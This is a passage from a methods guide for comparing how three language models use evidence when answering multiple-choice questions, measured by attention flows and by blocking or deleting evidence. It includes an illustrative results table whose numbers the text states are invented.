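8. Compare models on the questions they share, and repeat the comparison with matched confidence.
9. Recompute the flows without the first token, and report how much attention it receives.
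10. Give the result for random spans next to the result for the evidence.
11. Block the same connection over the same relative depth in each model, and delete the evidence.
12. Resample whole passages, and report an interval for the difference between the models.

The table below shows how the main results could look, but **all its numbers are invented**. The "lead" is the logit of the correct option minus the highest logit among the other options. The table gives the average loss of lead as a percentage of the average original lead, because models can differ in the scale of their logits. Brackets contain 95% intervals.

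| Invented results | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers scored | 36 of 36 | 28 of 28 | 12 of 48 |
| Accuracy on 500 questions | 84% | 73% | 90% |
| Shared questions, all answered correctly | 310 | 310 | 310 |
| Evidence share of five flows | 0.17 | 0.11 | Not comparable |
| Evidence ÷ non-evidence | 1.8 (1.7–1.9) | 1.9 (1.8–2.0) | Not comparable |
| Random spans with a lower flow than the evidence | 88% | 90% | Not comparable |
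| Lead lost when evidence → option is blocked | 45% (39–51) | 20% (15–25) | Not comparable |
| Lead lost when a random span is blocked | 3% | 2% | Not comparable |
| Lead lost when the evidence is deleted | 85% (79–91) | 82% (75–89) | 88% (82–94) |

Models A and B both lost most of their lead when the evidence was deleted, so Model B's lower evidence share does not mean that it relied less on the evidence. The two models differ in the route by which the evidence affected the answer. Blocking the connection from evidence to option reduced Model A's lead by about half as much as deletion did, and Model B's by only a quarter as much, so more of the evidence's effect in Model B probably came through the question or directly to the answer position. For Model C, the table shows how much the answer depended on the evidence, but not the route.
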